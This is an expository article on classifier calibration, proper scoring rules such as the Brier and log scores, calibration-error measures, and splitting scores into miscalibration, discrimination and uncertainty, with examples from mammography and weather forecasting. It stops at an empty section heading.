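# Calibrated confidence from classifiers: scoring rules, their decomposition, and probabilities without a prior

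## What a classifier reports and what calibration means

A classifier is a procedure that assigns a case to a class based on a description of the case. For example, a spam filter classifies emails, and a screening program classifies mammograms. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that is higher when the case looks more like a member of the class, and then compare it with a threshold. A spam filter sends emails that score above the threshold to the junk folder. The case's label is its true class, which somebody may learn later. With two classes, the label is usually written as Y = 1 for a member of the class (a "positive") and Y = 0 for anything else (a "negative").

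People often read a classifier's score as a probability. If a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.9, they take it to mean that nine in ten such emails are spam. Scores are calibrated when this reading is correct. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on the number itself, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the risk is above a certain level.

A classifier can give a case a high score even when the case probably does not belong to the class, as breast screening shows. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, applied two AI models that score risk from 0 to 100 to mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The 129,385 examinations included 739 cancers detected at screening and 208 found between screening rounds. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that belong to the class, was therefore about 0.7%.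 Among the examinations with the highest 5% of scores, slightly under 90% showed no cancer.

Bayes' rule explains why, and it is simplest in odds (a probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p):

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | Y = 1) / P(evidence | Y = 0)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the case belongs to the class than if it does not. In the Norwegian data, the odds before looking at the score were 947 to 128,438, or about 1 to 136. The top 5% was about 6,470 examinations. If a tenth of those were cancers, about 68% of women with cancer and 4.5% of women without it had a top score, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. Multiplying the earlier odds by 15 gives 15 to 136, roughly 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. In a clinic where one woman in ten has cancer, the odds start at 1 to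 9, and the same ratio would raise them to 15 to 9, a probability of about 63%.

### Why a raw score is not yet a probability

Some scores do not look like probabilities. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, can give a case a score of 2.3 or −0.4. It separates two classes with a boundary that keeps as wide a margin as possible on either side, and the score is the case's signed distance from that boundary, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*.

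A neural network's output is more tempting. Its last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K, and the softmax function converts them:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

The formula guarantees that the results are positive and add up to one for any logits. Logits of 2 and 0 yield 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling all the network's logits changes the results for the same case to 0.98 and 0.02, without changing which class the network picks for any input. Both pairs are positive and add up to one, but 0.88 and 0.98 cannot both match how often such cases belong to the class. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) states in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that numbers between 0 and 1 count as probabilities only once they represent the chance that a prediction is correct.

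Different methods err in different directions. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the older experiments. The outputs of SVMs and boosted trees cluster near 0.5, while those of deep networks and naive Bayes (which combines features as if they were independent) cluster near 0 and 1 and are overconfident. Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to the overconfidence of deep networks in 2017, but the claim no longer holds for neural networks in general. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a newer design for images, tend to be better calibrated than the convolutional networks before them, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports that some recent models are among the best calibrated. Model size does not fully explain overconfidence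 either, since Lane also cites a proof that logistic regression, a small and simple model, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data.

Commercial products can report both kinds of number together. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes a system that gives each mammogram two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The "case score" expresses confidence, relative to the training database, that the image shows a cancer now. The "risk score" is the probability of a diagnosis within two years, and its "high" category starts at 1.6%. The description gives no basis for reading a case score of 80 as an 80% chance of cancer.

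### Calibration with two classes

Write S for the score a classifier gives to a randomly chosen case. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the group of emails it scores at 0.7 are spam. A single email cannot confirm or refute a score of 0.7 because, as Lane notes, the error is never zero. It is 0.3 if the email is spam and 0.7 if it is not.

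Calibration also depends on the population, so a claim that a classifier is calibrated needs to specify one. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists detected 136 cancers per 1,000 examinations that a mammography tool rated "elevated" in the reference group, but only 48.5 per 1,000 among women with earlier breast surgery. A probability that fitted the first group would be almost three times the rate detected in the second.

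To check calibration one needs many cases with known labels. Scores rarely repeat exactly, so the standard method puts neighbouring scores into bins and compares, in each bin, the average report with the share of positives. Meteorologists were doing this a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts:

| Forecast probability of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed share |
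|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |

A reliability diagram is a plot of such a table, with the average report on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Hallenbeck's points lie mostly a little above it, which means that it rained somewhat more often than the forecasts implied. (The two points at the top rest on one forecast each and deserve no weight.)

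The most common single-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. With N cases in bins b = 1, …, M, of which n_b fall into bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | observed share in b − average report in b |

If every forecast in the 1920 table sat at the middle of its bin, the ECE would be 0.049, or about five percentage points. Merging the bins into two, below 50% and above, lowers the ECE of the same forecasts to 0.032, because the slight overestimates between 20% and 40% cancel against underestimates in the same wide bin. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning scheme. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes a warning that the freedom to choose bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not.

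With a single bin, we compare only the average report with the base rate. In 1920 the average forecast was about 39%, and it rained after 42% of the forecasts. Agreement between the average report and the base rate is a much weaker condition than calibration. Calibration implies it, because averaging both sides of the definition over all scores gives a mean report equal to P(Y = 1). But the two can also agree when a classifier is badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to half the cases and 0.1 to the other half, while the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4. The average report equals the base rate of 0.5, but every report is wrong by 0.3.

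Medical statisticians call this condition calibration-in-the-large. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, place it lowest of four levels. The second level requires that the reports are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too close to the average. The third is the definition given above, which they call moderate calibration. The fourth requires the right probability for every combination of the input variables, and they regard it as utopian. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* sets out the same hierarchy, in which each level implies the one below. The lowest level is still useful for a quick check when a model is moved to a new setting. A model from a hospital with many sick patients may systematically overestimate risk in a hospital with few, and comparing the average report with the observed rate shows this immediately.

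### More than two classes

When there are K classes, the classifier reports K probabilities for each case, and there are several things one might want to be right about them. The literature has settled on three grades, here from weakest to strongest:

- Top-label calibration looks only at the largest reported probability. Among cases where it equals p, the predicted class is correct a share p of the time. Many authors call this confidence calibration.
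- Class-wise calibration takes each class in turn. Among cases where class k receives probability s, a share s belongs to class k.
- Full calibration takes the whole list of probabilities at once. Among cases that receive the list (s₁, …, s_K), a share s₁ belongs to class 1, a share s₂ to class 2, and so on.

A classifier can meet the weakest grade even if every probability it reports is wrong. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine two equally common kinds of patient. The classifier predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, each with a reported probability of 0.6. The first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Together they are right 60% of the time, so the classifier passes, although 0.6 is wrong for both kinds of patient. Gupta and Ramdas therefore require the match separately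 for each predicted class, and they reserve the name "top-label calibration" for this stricter version. The example works even if the two diseases are the only classes. Silva Filho and colleagues are therefore mistaken in describing all three grades as equivalent for two classes, since only the class-wise and full grades are.

Passing the class-wise grade as well is still no guarantee. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, construct a classifier for three classes that issues six different reports, all equally often. Each row below is one report; each cell gives the reported probability of a class and, after the arrow, how often that class really occurs when the classifier issues that report:

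| Report | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| E | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| F | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Class 1 receives probability 0.1 in the first two rows, where its true frequencies are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The reported probability also equals the average true frequency for every other value and every other class. The largest probability is always 0.6, and the predicted class is right 60% of the time. Yet none of the six reports matches the true frequencies of all three classes. For example, someone who receives the report (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) would prepare for a 10% chance of class 2, which never occurs with that report.

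Whether this matters depends on the decision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car whose camera system is 90% sure that the road ahead is empty. It makes a difference whether the remaining 10% is on a pedestrian or on an animal, and a top-label check cannot tell these apart. But full calibration demands enough cases for every possible list of probabilities, and according to Gupta and Ramdas it becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. Most published calibration figures for many-class problems therefore concern the top label only. (The ranking of the grades is not quite strict, either: Silva Filho and colleagues give a rare counterexample that is class-wise calibrated and fails the top-label test.)

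### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly once a threshold has turned scores into decisions. Discrimination is how well the scores separate positives from negatives, regardless of their numerical values. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this by plotting the hit rate, which is the share of positives above the threshold, against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negatives above it, as the threshold is lowered. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

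The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. As Dimitriadis and colleagues stress, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged, so it contains no information about calibration.

A forecaster can be perfect on one of these properties and poor on another. Suppose two artificial forecasters score a population with a base rate of 0.7, and both use a classification threshold of 0.5. The first reports 0.7 for every case. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. It classifies every case as positive, so its accuracy is 70%. The second reports 0.02 for every positive and 0.01 for every negative. Its AUC is 1, but its ECE is 0.69 when each score has its own bin. It classifies every case as negative, so its accuracy is 30%.

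Dietterich calls the constant forecaster "perfectly calibrated but useless", which is a little harsh, since anyone ignorant of the base rate would learn it. But its defect is worse than the second forecaster's, because recalibration can't fix it. Recalibration replaces each score with a function of that score, fitted on labelled cases. In an extreme example, replacing 0.02 with 1 and 0.01 with 0 makes the second forecaster perfect. The constant forecaster gives every case the same score, so any function of that score is also the same for every case and can't separate them.

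Milder versions occur in practice. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year heart risk, tested on two million British patients. The AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. Someone choosing on AUC alone would pick Framingham. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

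Optimizing for calibration alone can make a classifier less accurate. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a recalibration method on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. Averaged over seven networks, the method cut a class-wise measure of calibration error by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.483. Proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average for honest probabilities, guard against this because they penalize both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between classes.

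Calibration makes it simple to choose a decision threshold. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best threshold for a calibrated probability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If this ratio changes, the new threshold can be calculated the same way, without any new data. With an uncalibrated score, the best threshold has to be searched for again each time.

### Three meanings of "prior-free"

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability held before seeing the evidence. People call classifiers prior-free in three senses, which are easy to confuse.

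In one sense, a classifier is "without a prior" if it learns without a prior distribution over models or parameters. A Bayesian neural network starts with such a distribution over its possible weights and updates it on the training data. An SVM's training procedure searches for the best boundary without using one.

Classifier outputs also differ in whether they include a base rate. The likelihood ratio of 15 in the mammography example does not include one, so a doctor can combine it with whatever base rate applies to her patients. The 10% figure already includes the base rate of the Norwegian screening population.

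The last sense is about assumptions on the data. Gupta and Ramdas prove a calibration guarantee for a binning method that holds whatever the distribution of the data. Statisticians call such results distribution-free, though this one still requires that past and new cases come independently from the same source.

Fitting a curve that converts an SVM's distances into calibrated probabilities involves no prior over parameters, but it makes every probability depend on the base rate of the fitting data. A Bayesian, someone who holds degrees of belief and revises them by Bayes' rule, would therefore count the base rate twice if she multiplied her prior odds by the classifier's odds as if they were a likelihood ratio. With screening odds of 1 to 136 and classifier odds of 1 to 9, she would get odds of about 1 to 1,200 and wrongly conclude that a high cancer score makes cancer less likely.

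The first question is whether a classifier's scores can represent calibrated confidence, and how anyone could verify that they do. The second is whether a Bayesian can use evidence from a classifier built without a prior, and the answer may differ for each of the three senses.

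## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a penalty. Write q for the report, y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and S(q, y) for the penalty. Someone who believes that the event has probability p expects to pay

S(q; p) = p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, which only reverses the inequality.

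The number p can be a belief or a true frequency. If it is a belief, propriety means that a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting something else. If it is the true frequency of such events, someone who reports p will, under a strictly proper rule, score better in the long run than someone who reports another number. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, sets both facts as exercises. The second reading matters more for classifiers because a classifier has no beliefs to conceal. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a theorem that connects this reading with training. It states that a rule is proper exactly when, for every data distribution, the true probabilities given the inputs minimize the expected penalty.

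### Squared error and absolute error

The Brier score is the mean of the penalty (q − y)². One line of algebra gives its expected value:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and (q − p)² is zero only at q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 for reporting 1.

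Absolute error, |q − y|, does not reward honest probabilities. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p, the expected error of reporting q is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is a straight line in q. At p = 0.7 the line is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls all the way to q = 1. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so a forecaster scored by absolute error should round every belief to 0 or 1.

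Powers of the error above two also fail to reward honest reports, because they pull reports toward 0.5. Under cubed error, someone with a belief of 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.60. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that a penalty of the form φ(|y − q|) rewards honest reports exactly when the ratio φ′(t)/t is the same at t and at 1 − t. Squared error meets this condition because its ratio is always 2. The ratio is 1/t for absolute error and 3t for cubed error, so neither meets it.

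The log score also meets the condition. Its penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected penalty has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is again at the honest report, q = p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 0.7 and infinite for reporting 1.

### What accuracy and ECE let through

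Accuracy amounts to a penalty of 1 for a report on the wrong side of 0.5. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so 0.51 and 0.99 do as well as the honest report of 0.7. Accuracy can therefore miss differences between methods. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, study formulas for combining two probabilities for the same question. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging yields 0.55, multiplying the odds yields 0.63, and the formula for "at least one of two independent events" yields 0.86. All three results are above 0.5, so they get the same accuracy score.

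A worse defect of the ECE is that an uninformative forecaster can score better than an honest one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly never uses the same number twice. If each distinct report has its own bin, every bin holds a single case, its observed share is 0 or 1, and the ECE is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has one large bin and, with 100 cases, an ECE of about 0.04. The Brier score ranks them correctly, giving the honest forecaster 0.241 and the constant one 0.250. Wider bins narrow the gap in ECE but can't put the honest forecaster ahead. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for the ECE and the other calibration measures in use, replacing all reports by their average never raises the error on any data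 set.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) called measures that avoid this defect "truthful", and noted that truthfulness alone is not enough, since a measure that is always zero has it. Hartline and colleagues built a useful truthful measure, which splits the reports into two bins at a random boundary, squares the total error in each bin, adds the squares and divides by the squared number of cases. In the example with 100 cases, honest reports score 0.0024 on average and the constant report 0.0025. Both scores shrink towards zero as the number of cases grows, as they should for two calibrated forecasters, so even this measure cannot replace a score that rewards information.

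Rescaling a proper scoring rule can also make it improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which are rescaled so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting approaches zero as the number of forecasts grows.

### The curve behind a proper rule

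The expected penalty of an honest report, H(p) = S(p; p), is the rule's generalized entropy, which measures how uncertain the event is in the units of that rule. The divergence, d(q, p) = S(q; p) − H(p), is the expected extra penalty for reporting q when the probability is p. The split of a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty starts from these two functions. The table gives them for the two rules above and for the spherical score, which comes from psychology, with r(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²).

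| Rule | Penalty | Entropy H(p) | Divergence d(q, p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (q − y)² | p(1 − p) | (q − p)² |
| Log | −ln(probability given to what happened) | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) |
| Spherical | −(probability given to what happened)/r(q) | −r(p) | r(p) − (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))/r(q) |

For the log score, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory.

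The entropy determines the whole rule. The Savage representation, named after the statistician Leonard Savage, says that (apart from technicalities) a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

S(q, y) = H(q) + H′(q)(y − q)

for some concave function H, meaning one that bends downwards or runs straight. It is strictly proper when H has no straight stretches. Authors who count scores as rewards use a convex function instead. An early version of the result is due to John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp.

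*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that perhaps the best way to think about proper rules is with a graph of H over the interval from 0 to 1 and a tangent to it at the report q. The tangent's height at the right edge is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the penalty if it does not. For the Brier score at q = 0.7, the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent reaches 0.09 on the right and 0.49 on the left, which are (1 − 0.7)² and 0.7². The expected penalty under a belief p is the tangent's height at p. A tangent to a concave curve never goes below the curve, so the expected penalty is lowest when the tangent touches the curve at p, which is the tangent for the honest report. For any other tangent, the gap between it and the curve at p is the divergence.

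Conversely, every proper rule has a concave H. Under any rule, the expected loss of each report is a straight line in p. If the rule is proper, H(p) is the minimum of these lines at each p, and a minimum of straight lines is always concave. For accuracy, H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so its graph is two straight segments that meet at p = 0.5. The tangents at 0.51 and 0.99 are the same line, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two reports.

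*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) approximates the expected penalty for a small error as half the error's square times the curvature of H, so small errors matter more where H bends sharply. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The log score's curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which rises from 4 at p = 0.5 to 51 at p = 0.02. The spherical score's curvature falls from 2.8 at p = 0.5 to about 1.1 at p = 0.02, so it might suit finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

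### A score as an average over decisions

This curvature also describes decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the reported probability is at least t, and choose units so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. Then t is the best threshold for a calibrated probability. Write L_t(q, y) for the loss from this one decision: 1 − t for a miss, t for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule with zero penalty for a perfect report is a weighted sum of such losses:

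S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ w(t) L_t(q, y) dt, with w(t) ≥ 0

The weight w(t) is the curvature of H at t. For the Brier score it is 2, and if the event happens, integrating 2(1 − t) from q to 1 recovers the score (1 − q)². *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to the Fourier transform, which builds functions out of simple waves. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the result to estimate the score of a classifier whose probabilities are hidden. It can do this by asking yes/no questions about thresholds, because L_t depends on the report only through whether q reaches t.

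The choice of proper rule therefore determines how much each kind of decision counts. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001, and rises symmetrically towards 1. A threshold of 0.01 suits decisions where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, such as whether to order a cheap test for a deadly disease.

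According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is also a mixture of threshold losses, but with undesirable weights. The weights depend on the classifier's own scores, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain. Comparing two classifiers by AUC therefore judges them under different assumptions about how much each kind of error matters.

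The weights are easy to get backwards. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns AI agents that report their chance of finishing a task, proposes weights proportional to t(1 − t)³. These favour low thresholds, where misses are penalized more than false alarms, although the paper presents low thresholds as the place to catch overconfident predictions of success. Integrating over all thresholds gives a report of 0 before a success twice the penalty of a report of 1 before a failure. Someone mainly worried about overconfident agents would want the mirror image, t³(1 − t).

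Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases. Anna always reports 1% and Ben always reports 20%:

| | Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.362 |

Anna does slightly better on the Brier score because her number is slightly closer to the true probability, but Ben does clearly better on the log score. Anna's report leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, and Ben's at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2. The two ranges are about equally wide, but the log score gives far more weight to Anna's range. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that when two forecasts are equally far from the true probability, one above and one below, the less extreme forecast has the better expected log score.

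Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a reversal in real forecasts of solar flares. A Korean system had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite while the Irish system's was 0.587. Which system a user should choose depends on their decision threshold. A plot of the average loss at each threshold shows that the Irish forecasts were better up to about 0.30 and the Korean ones above 0.50. If one system had been better at every threshold, no proper rule could have reversed the ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, although under every proper rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

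### The dispute over the log score

Much of statistics uses the log score. The probability that a forecaster gives to a series of independent outcomes is the product of the individual probabilities, so the total log penalty is the negative log of this product. Maximum likelihood fits a model by minimizing that total. The likelihood-ratio cost used in forensic science is also a log score. According to *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), scoring rules other than the log score typically lose some statistical efficiency in exchange for robustness or easier computation.

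A second argument for the log score is that it is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. With three or more classes, it is the only proper rule with this property, up to rescaling and terms that do not depend on the report. With two classes, every rule is local because q fixes 1 − q. The theorem in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) therefore requires more than two outcomes, and locality gives no reason to prefer the log score for a two-class problem such as spam filtering.

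With three classes, the Brier score can rate a forecaster as better for giving less probability to the class that occurred. Suppose class 1 occurs, after one forecaster reported (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). The Brier score, which sums squared errors over the classes, is 0.50 for the first and 0.45 for the second, and lower is better. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a rule "implausible" if such reversals can happen however large the ratio between the two probabilities, and recommends that every evaluation include the log score. One can defend the Brier ranking because the first forecaster put half the probability on a class that did not occur, and someone may have acted on that. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have also wanted credit for near misses, which locality rules out. Such credit makes sense for ordered classes such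 as tumour stages, but the Brier score doesn't provide it, since it treats all wrong classes alike.

A more practical objection to the log score is that its penalties are unbounded. If a forecaster reports 0 and the event happens, the penalty is infinite, and so is the average over any number of cases. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this makes a wrong zero "an unforgivable sin". He preferred the Brier score, which he derived from axioms that include a symmetry requirement. The expected loss from believing theory A when B is true must equal the loss from believing B when A is true. The log score violates this requirement. Reporting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 1.61 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.01 adds 0.64. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, which describes the design of a training app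 for forecasters, Greenberg (2018) objects more simply that unbounded penalties let one or two terrible predictions decide a comparison, regardless of all other answers.

Still, there is a good case for penalizing confident errors harshly when the stakes are high. Suppose two forecasters are wrong, one at 99% confidence and the other at 99.9999%. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, although the second forecaster implied odds of a million to one. Their log penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. Anyone who would risk a great deal on the difference between 99% and 99.9999% needs a score that clearly separates them.

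Capping the log score by putting a floor under the reported probability makes it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, considers treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when computing the penalty. If the event happens, a forecaster then receives the same penalty for reporting 0 as for reporting 0.001, and anyone whose belief is below about 0.0027 does best by reporting 0. The Brier score needs no such floor. Schervish's formula gives a capped log score that is still proper, by keeping the log score's weights for thresholds between 0.001 and 0.999 and setting the rest to zero. The largest possible penalty is then about 6.9, but the rule is not strictly proper because it treats all reports below 0.001 alike.

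## Splitting a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A classifier can score poorly under a proper rule because its probabilities don't match how often the cases given those probabilities are positive, or because it gives positives and negatives much the same probability. Recalibration can fix the first fault but not the second, so it helps to know how much each contributes. The expected score under any proper rule splits exactly into parts that measure these contributions.

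### Two terms, then three

Q is the probability that a classifier reports for a randomly chosen case, C is the share of positives among all cases that get the same report, and π is the base rate. If 60% of the emails that a filter rates at 0.9 are spam, then Q = 0.9 and C = 0.6 for every email in that group. For a calibrated classifier, C always equals Q.

Among cases that share a report, the event has probability C. Their expected Brier penalty is therefore (Q − C)² + C(1 − C), by the same identity that showed the Brier score to be proper. Averaging over all cases (written E) gives the two-term split:

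E(Q − Y)² = E(Q − C)² + E[C(1 − C)]

The first term is miscalibration. The second, which statisticians call refinement, is the score the classifier would get if it replaced each report with the observed frequency of the outcome among cases given that report. Lower values are better for both terms.

Refinement still depends on the base rate, which the classifier doesn't control. Since C averages to π, E[C(1 − C)] equals π − E[C²], and E[C²] equals π² + E(C − π)². Substituting gives the three-term split:

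E(Q − Y)² = E(Q − C)² − E(C − π)² + π(1 − π)

The expected score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The earlier classifier reports 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the rest, when the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4. Its miscalibration is 0.3² = 0.09, its discrimination is 0.1² = 0.01 and the uncertainty is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.33. Someone who always reported the base rate would score 0.25. Recalibration would remove the 0.09 and lower the classifier's score to 0.24, slightly better than the base rate's.

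Miscalibration is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated. Discrimination is the variance of C. It is zero when the share of positives is the same for every report, as with a constant forecaster, and reaches its maximum when each report is given only to positives or only to negatives. That maximum equals the uncertainty term, so perfect discrimination cancels uncertainty completely, and the score can fall below the uncertainty term. Uncertainty is zero only if all cases have the same label.

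The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published the two-term split in 1963, for forecasts restricted to a few values such as tenths. Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, published the three-term version in 1973. The psychologist Yates (1982) points out in *External Correspondence* that Sanders used "resolution" for the refinement term, which should be small, while Murphy used it for the discrimination term, which should be large.

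In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that calibration does not test expertise, because a forecaster can always make the miscalibration term arbitrarily small. In their view, expertise lies in how the forecaster sorts cases into groups, which refinement measures. Changing the forecasts assigned to the groups does not change refinement, as long as no two groups end up with the same forecast.

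### The same split for any proper rule

The same derivation works for every proper rule, using the rule's entropy H and divergence d. By the definition of the divergence, a report of Q has expected penalty H(C) + d(Q, C) when the frequency is C. Averaging over cases splits the expected penalty into miscalibration, E d(Q, C), and refinement, E H(C).

For the third term, imagine someone who reports π for every case. Their average penalty is H(π), because π is the true share of positives overall. But one can also compute it group by group, which gives E H(C) + E d(π, C). The two results must agree, so E H(C) = H(π) − E d(π, C), and therefore

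E S(Q, Y) = E d(Q, C) − E d(π, C) + H(π)

The discrimination term is H(π) minus the average of H(C). It can't be negative, because H is concave and the average of a concave function's values is never above the function's value at the average input.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, present the two-term split for any proper rule with two outcomes, treating scores as rewards. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the three-term split for any finite number of outcomes. With more than two classes, Q, C and π become lists of probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, the miscalibration term is then zero only if the classifier meets the full grade of calibration.

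Under the log score, the three terms are standard quantities of information theory, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, set out:

| Term | Any proper rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | E d(Q, C) | E(Q − C)² | average Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from C |
| Discrimination | E d(π, C) | variance of C | mutual information between report and label |
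| Uncertainty | H(π) | π(1 − π) | Shannon entropy of the label |

The mutual information is the average drop in the label's entropy from learning the report. With two classes, both quantities are at most ln 2, about 0.69, but the miscalibration term has no upper limit. When a log score is infinite, as it is for the Korean solar-flare system, the miscalibration term must therefore be infinite.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also state that, of all functions of the score, C has the lowest expected loss under any proper rule, so recalibration can at most bring the miscalibration term to zero. Refinement remains, including any grouping loss from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Recalibration can make refinement worse by merging scores that had different outcome frequencies.

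### When one forecaster can imitate another

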